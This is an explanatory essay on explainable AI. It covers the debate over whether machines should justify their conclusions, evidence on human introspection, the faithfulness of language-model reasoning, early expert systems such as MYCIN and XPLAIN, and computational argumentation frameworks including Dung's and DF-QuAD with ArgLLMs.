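# Building machines that explain their conclusions through reasoning, and why machine argument is difficult

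## What is asked of a machine that gives reasons

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of computer science that tries to make AI systems explain their outputs in terms people can follow. This is difficult because most modern systems learn from data instead of following rules that someone wrote down, and what they learn is stored as an enormous set of numbers that even their developers cannot read as reasons. Such a system can give a correct answer without giving its user any reason to accept it. A system that writes fluent text can also give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. Getting a machine to argue for its conclusions is therefore a separate problem from getting the conclusions right, and researchers disagree about how much of it needs solving.

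### The dispute of 2017

On 22 June 2017 Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, gave a talk in Sydney that cast doubt on the whole enterprise. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* quotes him at some length, and his argument runs roughly like this:

1. When people explain a decision, they make up the explanation afterwards, and it may not be the true one.
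2. Machines may end up in the same place, with one system that finds the answer and another that generates an explanation for it.
3. A single explanation cannot show whether it is the true one. A bank that blames a refused loan on missing collateral may mean it, or may have disliked the applicant's skin colour.
4. A large collection of decisions can reveal a bias that no single decision reveals.
5. So anyone who wants to know whether a system is fair should look at its outputs, and not rely on its explanations.

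Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* reported Norvig's view as being that nobody should expect intelligent computers to explain themselves. His quoted words are milder. He thought it was good to have both the explanation and checks.

David Ferrucci answered within days. He had led the IBM team behind Watson, the question-answering system that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and he was in New York to present his new company, Elemental Cognition, in a conference keynote, *Machines as thought partners* (2017). "I need an explanation. I wanted to be able to critique it," he told Axios. He set out the thought behind this more fully in a 2019 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Ferrucci*:

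1. A person who acts on a machine's recommendation has to answer for the result.
2. To answer for a decision, a person must be able to say why it was reasonable and defend it against objections.
3. A bare recommendation, even from a system with a good record, contains nothing to defend or criticise.
4. So where people must answer for decisions, the machine has to supply a rationale that they can examine.

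Ferrucci's own example is his father's cardiac arrest, after which doctors told him that his father was brain dead. They based this on statistics, which gave a 98% chance of brain death for a case with four particular features. Ferrucci asked for evidence about his father's own brain, did not get it, and refused to sign the do-not-resuscitate order. About a day later his father was sitting up with no brain damage. One recovery is compatible with a 98% estimate, so the story is weak evidence that the doctors' method was bad. But it shows that Ferrucci wants a reason to cite something about the case at hand that an outsider can question.

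In the same interview, he concedes that human experts also often rely on hunches and averages, and that if driverless cars were ten times safer than human drivers, he is not sure he would care whether they could explain their decisions. Norvig started from the opposing view and has moved closer to his. In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Peter Norvig*, he says he wants explanations he can argue with, by raising a particular fact, asking what would have happened if it had been different, or asking what he would need to change.

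Norvig's and Ferrucci's views are mostly compatible. Norvig doubts that an explanation is good evidence of how a decision was made. Ferrucci wants grounds that he can test, and he could test them even if the machine had reached its answer some other way.

### How badly do people explain themselves?

The statistician Roger Peng (2017) wrote in *The Machines Learn But We Don’t* that the report of Norvig's talk amazed him, but that he found the talk's opening premise reasonable. That premise has a long research tradition behind it. The classic source is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. On this account, people explain a choice by consulting a theory of what would plausibly cause it, not by looking inward.

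In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. None of the 52 mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When a subject was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and the subject typically thought within 45 seconds of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some subjects had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that instead.

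Nisbett and Wilson point out limits to these results. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and then did no better than their subjects at guessing which influences mattered. They also argued that people correctly report the real cause when it is conspicuous and plausible.

Choice blindness seemed to strengthen the case. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter then used a card trick to hand them the other one. Participants caught no more than 26% of the swaps. In the rest, they justified a choice they had not made. A follow-up with 80 people compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones and found very few differences in the language. One participant, explaining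 the choice of a face they had actually rejected, said it looked kind and reminded them of a good friend.

Recent work has weakened both findings. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer version of the experiment that used photographs and no sleight of hand. The 41 participants objected aloud to 56.4% of the swaps, and the figure rose to 92.1% when the experimenters also counted swaps that people could pick out afterwards. Pupils widened even at swaps that nobody had objected to. Many people had noticed but kept quiet because they blamed a slip of the finger or thought the swap was part of the experiment. This supports their self-knowledge more than their explanations, because eight of the ten who never objected said they had still given reasons for the picture in front of them.

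Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, offer the most direct counter-evidence. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then stated how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The average correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films (1 would be perfect agreement). Observers who saw the same choices judged the weights less accurately than the choosers did, which suggests that the choosers knew something through introspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds a philosophical objection, arguing that sceptical readings of the stockings study confuse the causes of a decision with the deciding itself. A shopper may know how she compared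 the stockings without knowing what influenced the result.

So a narrower version of Norvig's premise holds. People are often right about considerations they knowingly weighed, but unreliable about influences they would not think of as reasons. Skin colour in a loan decision may well be such an influence, so his advice to look across many decisions holds up better than the premise he drew it from.

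### Does human failure excuse machines?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics overrate how transparent people are and so hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates their case in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if it is, the complaint that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

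Hill does not dispute the claim about humans but rejects the inference drawn from it. We tolerate hidden processes in people because they are fairly uniform, change slowly, and have a long record. Machine processes vary with each system's data and goals, and they change fast. A system could discriminate in ways nobody has seen before, and a human-sounding rationale would help to hide it. This seems right, though it makes the required standard depend on how strange a given system is, and a simple credit-scoring formula is less strange than a hiring committee.

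One can also hold people to the higher standard asked of machines. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that the harm of opaque decisions lies in their effect on the autonomy of the people affected, and that harm is the same whether a person or a program decides. Comparison with people is still useful for deciding how detailed an explanation should be. A hiring committee tells a candidate that the references were unconvincing. It does not describe its members' neural activity, and applicants do not want it to.

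### A doctor asks why

Suppose an AI system reads the notes of a patient with a bacterial chest infection and recommends the antibiotic doxycycline. The doctor had amoxicillin in mind and asks why. The terms below distinguish several possible kinds of reply that everyday language confuses.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | A statement offered as a reason | "Amoxicillin is a penicillin." |
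| Argument | One or more premises offered as reasons to accept a conclusion | "Amoxicillin is a penicillin, and this patient must not take penicillins, so this patient must not take amoxicillin." |
| Valid argument | An argument whose conclusion must be true if its premises are | The amoxicillin argument is valid even if the allergy entry in the notes is a clerical error. |
| Sound argument | A valid argument with true premises | The amoxicillin argument is sound only if this patient really must avoid penicillins. |
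| Explanation | An account of why something is so, or of how a decision came about | "The system chose doxycycline because most similar patients in its training data received it." |
| Justification | Reasons that entitle someone to believe a conclusion, whether or not they caused the machine to reach it | A confirmed allergy entitles the doctor to rule out amoxicillin, even if the system ignored it. |
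| Proof | An argument in which every step follows with certainty from accepted starting points | Two even numbers 2a and 2b add up to 2(a + b), so their sum is even. |

Norvig was talking about explanations of decisions, while Ferrucci was talking mainly about justification. Doctors rarely get proofs, and the full case for doxycycline is a defeasible argument, one that gives good reason for its conclusion but can be overturned by new information, such as the fact that the patient is pregnant.

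### How a language model writes its reasons

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a vast body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. To answer the doctor, the program converts the notes and the question into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, calculates a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The same loop produces a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. This text can improve the answer because everything already written feeds into the next round. A model that has written "allergic to penicillin", for example, can use those words ten lines later. Developers often train the model further by rewarding correct final answers, which reinforces whatever reasoning text tends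 to lead to them.

Nothing in this procedure ensures that the text describes the arithmetic that produced it. The program performs billions of operations to produce each piece of a word, and the text records only the piece. Training on human writing favours reasons that a competent person might give, and rewards for correct answers favour text that precedes correct answers, but neither compares the text with the computation. The program may in effect have chosen doxycycline before it writes the first line of reasoning. If the doctor asks why after the answer, the program composes its reply from the conversation so far, much like the explaining system that Norvig imagined. Such replies can still be informative. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, after being trained to choose according to randomly generated preferences, could state the weights behind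 their choices with moderate accuracy. That is well short of a guarantee, and finding out whether a particular stated reason affected the answer requires an experiment on the model.

### Four demands

When the doctor asks "why?", he or she may be asking for four things: that the conclusion is right, that the steps follow, that the stated reasons are the ones the machine actually used, and that the doctor can understand them. An answer can meet any of these demands and fail another.

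A system can reach the right conclusion through bad reasoning. For example, it may correctly recommend doxycycline for a patient but argue that the drug is suitable because doctors prescribe it widely. Doctors also prescribe amoxicillin widely, so the argument favours neither drug. This flaw does not matter to a doctor who only wants the right drug today, but it is a serious problem for one who must defend the prescription to a colleague.

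A system can also make only valid inferences and still recommend the wrong drug, which may harm the patient, if it reasons from another patient's notes. Checking the logic will not catch this error, so someone has to check the premises against the patient.

A stated reason is faithful if it matches what actually produced the answer, but a faithful reason can still be a bad one. A system might report truthfully that it picked doxycycline because this ward usually does. A good reason that is unfaithful is harder to spot. The system might cite the patient's allergy, and the allergy might be real and the argument against amoxicillin sound, yet the system would have recommended doxycycline even with the allergy deleted from the notes, because of the ward's habits. The doctor can safely use that justification for this patient. She would be wrong to infer that the system checks for allergies, and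 the mistake could hurt the next patient, who is allergic to doxycycline. Ferrucci's kind of reason may be enough for a single decision, but anyone who means to rely on the system again also needs to know what drives its answers, and Norvig's checks across many cases can provide evidence of this that no single answer can.

Finally, whether an explanation produces understanding depends on the listener. A doctor can read a short, clear paragraph and understand exactly why the system recommends a drug, even if that drug will harm the patient. But if the patient needs treatment within the hour, she can't use forty pages of correct pharmacology, even if every step is valid and the reasons given are the system's real ones. Mathematicians now face an extreme version of this problem with AI proofs that a computer has checked line by line but that people cannot yet follow.

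## Choosing the kind of account the listener needs

The builders of a system that gives reasons must decide early what kind of account it will give, because a program can only report what it was built to keep. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a review of the early work, uses the example of a program that concludes that a clogged fuel filter caused a car engine to fail. The program could give a record of its steps, saying that the driver reported spluttering and that one of its rules links spluttering to the filter. Or it could justify the rule by saying that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. A driver who had suspected the battery would want to know why the program chose the filter instead.

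### MYCIN's record of its steps

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious infections, is the classic program that explains itself with a record. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that the team drew from specialists. According to one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*. The rule rates this evidence at 0.8, where 1 means certainty.

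The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could conclude something about the organism's identity and checked their conditions. If it lacked a fact that a condition required, finding that fact became a new goal, and it tried further rules or asked the doctor. MYCIN saved this process as a tree of goals, recording which questions and rules it had used for each goal and whether each rule had succeeded.

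Two commands let the doctor move around the tree. WHY, typed in reply to a question, went up to the goal that the question served and printed the rule that connected them. HOW went down and printed whatever had established a fact. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example that runs like this:

1. MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY.
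2. MYCIN replied that the answer would help to determine the organism's category. It had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had not caught it in hospital, a rule gave evidence of 0.8 that it belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.
3. The doctor typed WHY again. MYCIN replied that it needed the category to work out the organism's identity, and printed the rule for doing so.
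4. The doctor asked HOW it had established the point about oxygen, and MYCIN named the rule.
5. The doctor asked HOW it had established that the organism was gram-negative. MYCIN replied "You said so" and cited question 11.

These explanations were faithful, because MYCIN printed the rules it had actually run. But at first it could not explain its choice of drugs this way, because its programmers had written that part as ordinary code rather than as rules. And if a doctor doubted a rule, the program could not justify it.

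### The reasons that the rules left out

One rule told MYCIN not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight (under seven in some accounts). William Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he joined the project in January 1975 and by April had written an essay called "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?" He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The rule exists because the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN did not need this information to give the right advice, so nobody had put it in.

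The omission became a serious problem when Clancey tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules with a tutoring program called GUIDON. He points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that someone who knows why a rule holds also knows when to break it. A student who has learned only the rule can't work out that tetracycline is worth giving to a child, even though it stains teeth, if it would stop an infection that may kill the child.

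He found other gaps too. A student might ask why MYCIN brought up alcoholism before steroids, expecting a medical reason, when the reason could be that someone had entered the alcoholism rule first. That rule also required the patient to be over 17. The age condition was there only to keep the program from asking whether children were alcoholics, but in a printed rule it looked just like the conditions that were medical evidence. The numbers were also ambiguous, because they mixed the strength of the evidence with how important it was to consider a diagnosis.

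Experts could not always fill these gaps. When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Justifications also have no natural stopping point. The one for the tetracycline rule can continue down to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey advises stopping once the explanation reaches something the listener already understands, which for most people includes why black teeth are undesirable.

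### XPLAIN and the kept reasons

William Swartout met the same problem in an MIT program that advised on digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous in excess. In spring 1979 he had medical students and junior doctors use the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program could not answer, so Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) compares the program to someone who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder.

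His solution, XPLAIN, was a program that wrote the advice program and kept a record of why it had written each part:

1. People supplied causal facts about the heart. For example, low potassium makes parts of the heart more likely to set their own rhythm, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance. Too much digitalis has the same effect.
2. They also supplied general principles, such as this one: if a finding causes a danger that the drug also causes, give less of the drug to patients who have that finding.
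3. XPLAIN searched the facts for everything that fitted the principle. It found low potassium and high calcium, and for each of them it wrote a step that checked the patient and lowered the dose if necessary.
4. It stored the connection between each step and the principle and facts behind it, and put these into English when a user typed "why".

The old program had answered a "why" question about calcium by listing its current tasks, the last of which was to "check sensitivity due to calcium". XPLAIN explained the danger to the heart and the resulting cut in the dose. It also kept a record of what it had already told the user, so after explaining potassium, it gave a shorter answer about calcium and pointed out the similarity.

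XPLAIN's justifications were therefore also faithful, because it printed the same reasons it had used to build the advice program. However, people had to write out the medical theory first, and the theory could be wrong. Clancey later argued that such justifications record why designers built a model as they did but do not prove it correct. A language model can write a paragraph like XPLAIN's in seconds, but its developers did not build it from a list of medical principles, so it has no stored record linking such principles to its advice.

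### What people want when they ask why

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) starts from the listener, surveying more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. Miller complains that AI researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

One of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was to leave the door closed, but a bad one if the alternative was to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. Researchers call the alternative the foil, and knowing it makes the explainer's job easier. To explain why a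 picture shows a beetle rather than a spider, one can mention the six legs and ignore the eyes and wings.

People often leave the foil unstated, so a system has to ask for it or guess, perhaps by assuming that the listener expected what normally happens. Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil, and think that a curious person may want the whole causal story. That seems right for some students, but a doctor who had another drug in mind has an obvious foil.

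People also want only a few causes. Miller mentions a story about a fatal car crash that contains over 20 events and 30 causes in just a few paragraphs. Listeners settle on one or two, favouring causes that are unusual, recent or under someone's control. Statistics alone tend not to satisfy them, which fits Ferrucci's reaction to the 98% figure for his father.

Finally, people expect a speaker to build on what they already know. In one experiment, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and then explained the assault to someone else. They changed their explanations depending on whether they thought the listener already knew about George or about the circumstances of the fight, and chose unusual facts that the listener didn't know. These studies show much about what listeners expect, but they don't establish whether an AI system that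 meets those expectations improves anyone's decisions.

*Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, by Wallis and Shortliffe, describes an early prototype, from the same research tradition as MYCIN, that built on what the listener already knew. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. Every concept in a causal chain had a complexity score, and the program skipped concepts that were too simple or too difficult for the user, unless they were especially important. It told a user at level 3 that overactive parathyroid glands raise the level of calcium in the blood, which causes kidney stones. When the user asked for more detail, it added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. When a user at level 7 asked how the glands caused bone breakdown, it described the cells and molecules involved.

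Language models have made the wording much easier, since a user can ask for the same answer in simpler or more technical terms. But a language model writes each version separately, so the simple one may rest on different reasons from the technical one, whereas that prototype produced both from a single stored chain of causes.

### One recommendation, three accounts

Take the earlier case in which the patient's penicillin allergy is real but the system recommends doxycycline because of the ward's habits. Here are three invented accounts of the recommendation:

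| Listener | Account | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | "Doxycycline is preferable to amoxicillin here because the notes record a penicillin allergy, and amoxicillin is a penicillin. Reconsider if the patient is pregnant." | What led the system to its choice, and so whether it takes account of allergies at all |
| Patient | "You have a chest infection, and this antibiotic should treat it. You should not take penicillin, because your notes say you are allergic. Tell us if that is wrong, or if you might be pregnant." | The other possible drugs, and how certain the diagnosis is |
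| Auditor | "The system read the diagnosis, the allergy entry and the ward's past prescriptions. We deleted the allergy entry and ran the case again, and it still chose doxycycline. It chose doxycycline in 92 of the ward's last 100 chest infections." | Whether doxycycline is right for this patient |

The doctor's account is a contrastive justification, and it is true. If it began "The system chose doxycycline because", it would be a false explanation, since the allergy made no difference to the choice. Only the auditor's account reveals the problem, but it would be little help to a doctor with a patient waiting. The builder can't produce the auditor's account from the other two, so has to make sure in advance that the system saves its inputs and that someone can rerun old cases.

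### Can a selected account mislead?

Selecting and simplifying give a system, or the company behind it, many ways to mislead. Psychologists used the car crash story to study how people choose causes. People who imagined themselves as the dead man's relatives tended to wish he had acted differently, for instance by not taking an unusual route home. Those who took the side of the other driver's family more often focused on what that driver had done. Both groups had the same facts, so a hospital that wanted to avoid blame could pick a true cause that shifted the blame to someone else.

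Simplification can also produce falsehoods. Medical students long learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Clancey notes that research has discredited this explanation, although it is still a useful memory aid. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the aim is to get people to do something positive. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that listeners can rely on an explanation. Southwick has a better standard, which is that a good explanation lets the user act on the conclusion or refute it. He warns that some explanations make people happy with a conclusion without equipping them to refute it.

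The best reply to the critics is that a full record can also mislead. When the old digitalis program explained how it had handled a patient's underactive thyroid, it reported adding the condition to one list, removing it from another, setting a number to 0.67 and adding the condition to a third list. Swartout observes that most of this was record-keeping, and that it barely hinted at the important point, that the patient would get a lower dose.

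Contrast also makes it harder for a speaker to give an evasive explanation. If the doctor asks why doxycycline rather than amoxicillin, a reason that applies equally to both drugs doesn't answer the question. This works less well when the system has to guess which alternative the listener has in mind, because it may guess one that makes the question easy to answer.

A third reply is that leaving steps out is safer than replacing them with something false, provided the listener can ask for the missing steps. The kidney stone program left steps out and gave them on request. Even so, its short answer sounded more certain than it should have, because it omitted both the link from calcium in the urine to calcium stones and that link's certainty of only 0.5.

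Some evidence suggests that builders should not leave too much out of an explanation. Miller describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in how accurate they were and how many of the causes they covered. Accurate and full explanations gave people the best understanding of the system, but had a poorer balance of benefits and drawbacks. People liked accurate but partial explanations least, and asked for more clarification of them. The study is a weak guide to medicine because it tested only song recommendations.

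All of these replies work best when there is a record to back up the summary. MYCIN's WHY command retrieved what the program had already stored, whereas a language model that is asked for more detail only writes more text. To make the details worth asking for, builders should separately save what the model read, which other programs it ran and what they returned.

### A procedure for choosing

Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, recommend asking what the listener will do with an explanation. They also distinguish questions about why a system reached a result, why it did not reach another, and how to change the result. Together with the work above, this suggests the following procedure:

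1. Find out what the listener has to do next, such as treat a patient, take a medicine or decide whether the hospital should keep using the system.
2. Find out what the listener expected instead. Ask if possible. Otherwise assume the normal alternative, and say so.
3. Choose the kind of account. Someone checking the system needs a record of what it did, and someone who must defend the decision needs a justification. A person surprised by the result needs the difference between it and the expected one, while a person who wants a different result needs to know what would change it.
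4. Leave out what the listener already knows, but keep anything that could reverse the decision, such as a possible pregnancy.
5. Make clear whether the account justifies the recommendation or explains how the system reached it, and claim the second only if a record or a test supports it.
6. Keep the fuller record, and give the listener a way to see it.

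## Building the argument as a structure of claims, supports and attacks

MYCIN and XPLAIN could answer follow-up questions because they had stored the information needed for the answers. A machine that can argue, and revise its conclusion when given a better argument, needs to store the argument itself: the conclusion, the reasons for and against it, and how much each reason counts. Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of AI, have studied such structures for more than thirty years. Recently they have started using language models to fill them in.

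### Conclusions that new information can overturn

In classical deduction, the logic of valid arguments, adding premises never removes a conclusion. The allergy argument against amoxicillin holds whatever else the doctor learns, unless she rejects one of its premises. But new facts can overturn most practical advice. The case for doxycycline fails if the patient turns out to be pregnant, even though everything that supported it is still true.

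The list of exceptions to the rule has no obvious end. If the rule recommended doxycycline only for patients who are not pregnant, not allergic to it, not small children, and so on, the doctor would have to check every exception before concluding anything. Contradictions cause more trouble, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Notes that record a patient as both allergic and not allergic to penicillin would prove that the patient should have any drug at all. Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Toward Artificial Argumentation* that people whose information is incomplete or inconsistent often weigh arguments for and against a position instead.

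The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the parts of such a defeasible argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Here they are for doxycycline:

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | "Give this patient doxycycline." |
| Grounds | Give the facts of the case | "The patient has a bacterial chest infection and a penicillin allergy." |
| Warrant | Connects facts of this kind to the claim | "Doxycycline suits people with chest infections who can't take penicillins." |
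| Backing | Gives reasons to trust the warrant | Clinical trials and treatment guidelines |
| Qualifier | States how firmly the claim follows | "Presumably" |
| Rebuttal | Names circumstances that defeat the argument | "Unless the patient is pregnant." |

In these terms, MYCIN's builders stored the tetracycline rule as a warrant without its backing, so Clancey could not see the reason for the rule. The 0.8 on MYCIN's rule about *Neisseria* was a qualifier.

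A defeasible argument, unlike a valid one, has a place for a rebuttal, and someone can then rebut that rebuttal, for instance by pointing out that the pregnancy test belongs to another patient. Toulmin's scheme has no procedure for working out which conclusions still stand after such an exchange.

### Dung's framework

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, supplied one. Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist in Bangkok, wanted to give a scientific account of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". He did it by ignoring what arguments contain. His argumentation framework has only two components, a set of arguments and a relation that records which arguments attack which. He then defined:

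- **Conflict-free set:** a set in which no argument attacks any member of the set.
- **Acceptable argument:** an argument is acceptable with respect to a set if, for everything that attacks the argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. In other words, the set defends it.
- **Admissible set:** a conflict-free set that defends all its members.
- **Grounded extension:** the result of starting with the empty set, replacing it with all the arguments it defends, and repeating until nothing changes. (This recipe works for any finite framework. Dung's general definition is the least fixed point of the same operation.)

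Atkinson and colleagues give a medical example with three arguments:

- A1: The patient has high blood pressure, so prescribe diuretics.
- A2: The patient has high blood pressure, so prescribe beta blockers.
- A3: The patient has emphysema, a lung disease that is a contraindication for beta blockers (a reason not to give them).

A1 and A2 attack each other, because the example assumes that giving one treatment rules out the other. A3 attacks A2. The grounded extension comes out as follows:

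1. The empty set can't counter any attack, so it defends only arguments that nothing attacks. The only one is A3, and the set becomes {A3}.
2. {A3} still defends A3. It also defends A1, because A1's only attacker is A2, and A3 attacks A2. It doesn't defend A2, because nothing attacks A3. The set becomes {A1, A3}.
3. {A1, A3} defends exactly A1 and A3, so the process stops.

The doctor should therefore prescribe diuretics. Without the emphysema, every argument would have an attacker, step 1 would add nothing, and the grounded extension would be empty. That result is also useful, because it shows that the notes give no grounds for choosing between the drugs. Dung also defined a bolder standard, the preferred extension, which is an admissible set not contained in any larger admissible set. Without the emphysema there would be two of these, {A1} and {A2}, and a bold reasoner could pick either.

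Dung showed that several existing logics for reasoning with incomplete information were special cases of his framework, which helps to explain its influence. But the framework treats every successful attack as total, so a mild side effect defeats a recommendation as completely as a fatal allergy does. It also has no separate relation for one argument supporting another, and it requires someone to supply the arguments.

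For a narrow subject, people can do that by hand. Atkinson and colleagues describe Capsule, a prescribing aid from the 1990s that drew arguments for and against each drug from a treatment database and the patient's records. The arguments concerned earlier reactions, interactions with other drugs, the patient's preferences and cost. In a trial with 42 clinicians and 36 simulated cases, Capsule improved the quality of prescribing and brought it closer to the guidelines. The trial is good evidence that structured arguments can help professionals, but few questions have a database like Capsule's to draw on.

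### Adding supports and numbers

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. The base score is the argument's strength when considered on its own. A fixed rule then calculates a final strength for each argument from its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters.

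The systems below mostly use a rule named DF-QuAD (short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate"), which Antonio Rago, Francesca Toni and colleagues published in 2016. One starts with the outermost arguments, which have no attackers or supporters and so keep their base scores, and works inwards to the claim. For each argument:

1. Combine the strengths v₁, v₂, …, vₙ of its attackers into one number, *a* = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ). If it has no attackers, *a* = 0.
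2. Combine the strengths of its supporters in the same way into *s*.
3. Take its base score *b* and calculate its strength:
   - if *s* = *a*, the strength is *b*;
   - if *s* > *a*, the strength is *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*);
   - if *a* > *s*, the strength is *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*).

If support outweighs attack by 0.2, the argument's score moves a fifth of the way from its base score to 1, and if attack outweighs support by the same amount, it moves a fifth of the way to 0.

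This example adapts one from *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026), with invented scores. The claim is "prescribe drug X", with a neutral base score of 0.5. One argument, "X treats this condition effectively", supports the claim with a score of 0.8. Another, "X often upsets the stomach", attacks it with a score of 0.6. Support outweighs attack by 0.2, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The system accepts the claim because its strength is above the threshold of 0.5.

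The doctor then adds a contraindication of strength 0.9 that attacks the supporting argument. The supporting argument's strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. Attack now outweighs support by 0.52, so the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.24, and the system rejects the claim without the doctor editing the verdict directly.

The result also depends on where she attaches that reason. One could object that a contraindication makes X dangerous but not less effective, so the contraindication should attack the claim directly. The two attackers then combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96, and the claim ends at 0.42, rejected by a much narrower margin.

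Repeating an argument can also change the outcome. Suppose that there is no contraindication, but the stomach objection appears twice in different words, at 0.6 each time. The two copies combine to 0.84, which is more than the supporting argument's 0.8, so the claim falls to 0.48. The system now rejects a drug that it accepted before, without any new information. Although the arithmetic is exact, the outcome can depend on how someone divides the case into arguments.

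### Letting a language model write the arguments

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, used language models to supply both the arguments and the scores. Their systems, which they call ArgLLMs, judge whether a statement is true:

1. The program asks a language model for one argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model may decline if it finds no convincing argument. In a deeper version, the program then asks for a supporter and an attacker of each of those arguments, which makes six arguments besides the claim.
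2. The program asks the model how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that each argument makes a compelling case. These answers become the base scores. The claim itself gets either a neutral 0.5 or the model's confidence that it is true.
3. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's strength. The program answers "true" if it is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

The researchers tested this on three datasets, with 500 claims from each, half of them true. TruthfulClaim tests whether a model falls for common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires it to work out which facts bear on a claim, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. They compared ArgLLMs with asking the model directly, asking for its confidence in the claim, and letting it write a chain of thought first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the version with one layer of arguments:

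| Model and dataset | Direct question | Confidence | Chain of thought | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, model scores claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 78 | 79 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 77 | 74 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 74 | 71 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 85 | 82 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

These figures are dated, since current models are far stronger. Arguing reduced accuracy only a little when the model also scored the claim, but usually reduced it a good deal when the claim started at 0.5. Freedman and colleagues think the advantage of ArgLLMs is that people can see the reasoning and correct it, not that the answers are more accurate.

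### What contestability guarantees

A system is contestable if people can dispute its reasoning and reliably correct it. A user can argue with a chatbot, but nothing guarantees that a good objection will change its answer in the right direction, or at all. For ArgLLMs, Freedman and colleagues proved a guarantee. An argument is pro if there is an even number of attacks on the path from it to the claim, and con if the number is odd. (An attack on an attacker therefore helps the claim.) Under DF-QuAD:

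- raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never increases it;
- adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

The doctor's contraindication attacks a supporting argument, so its path contains one attack and it is a con argument. The proof shows that the contraindication could not have made the system more willing to prescribe X.

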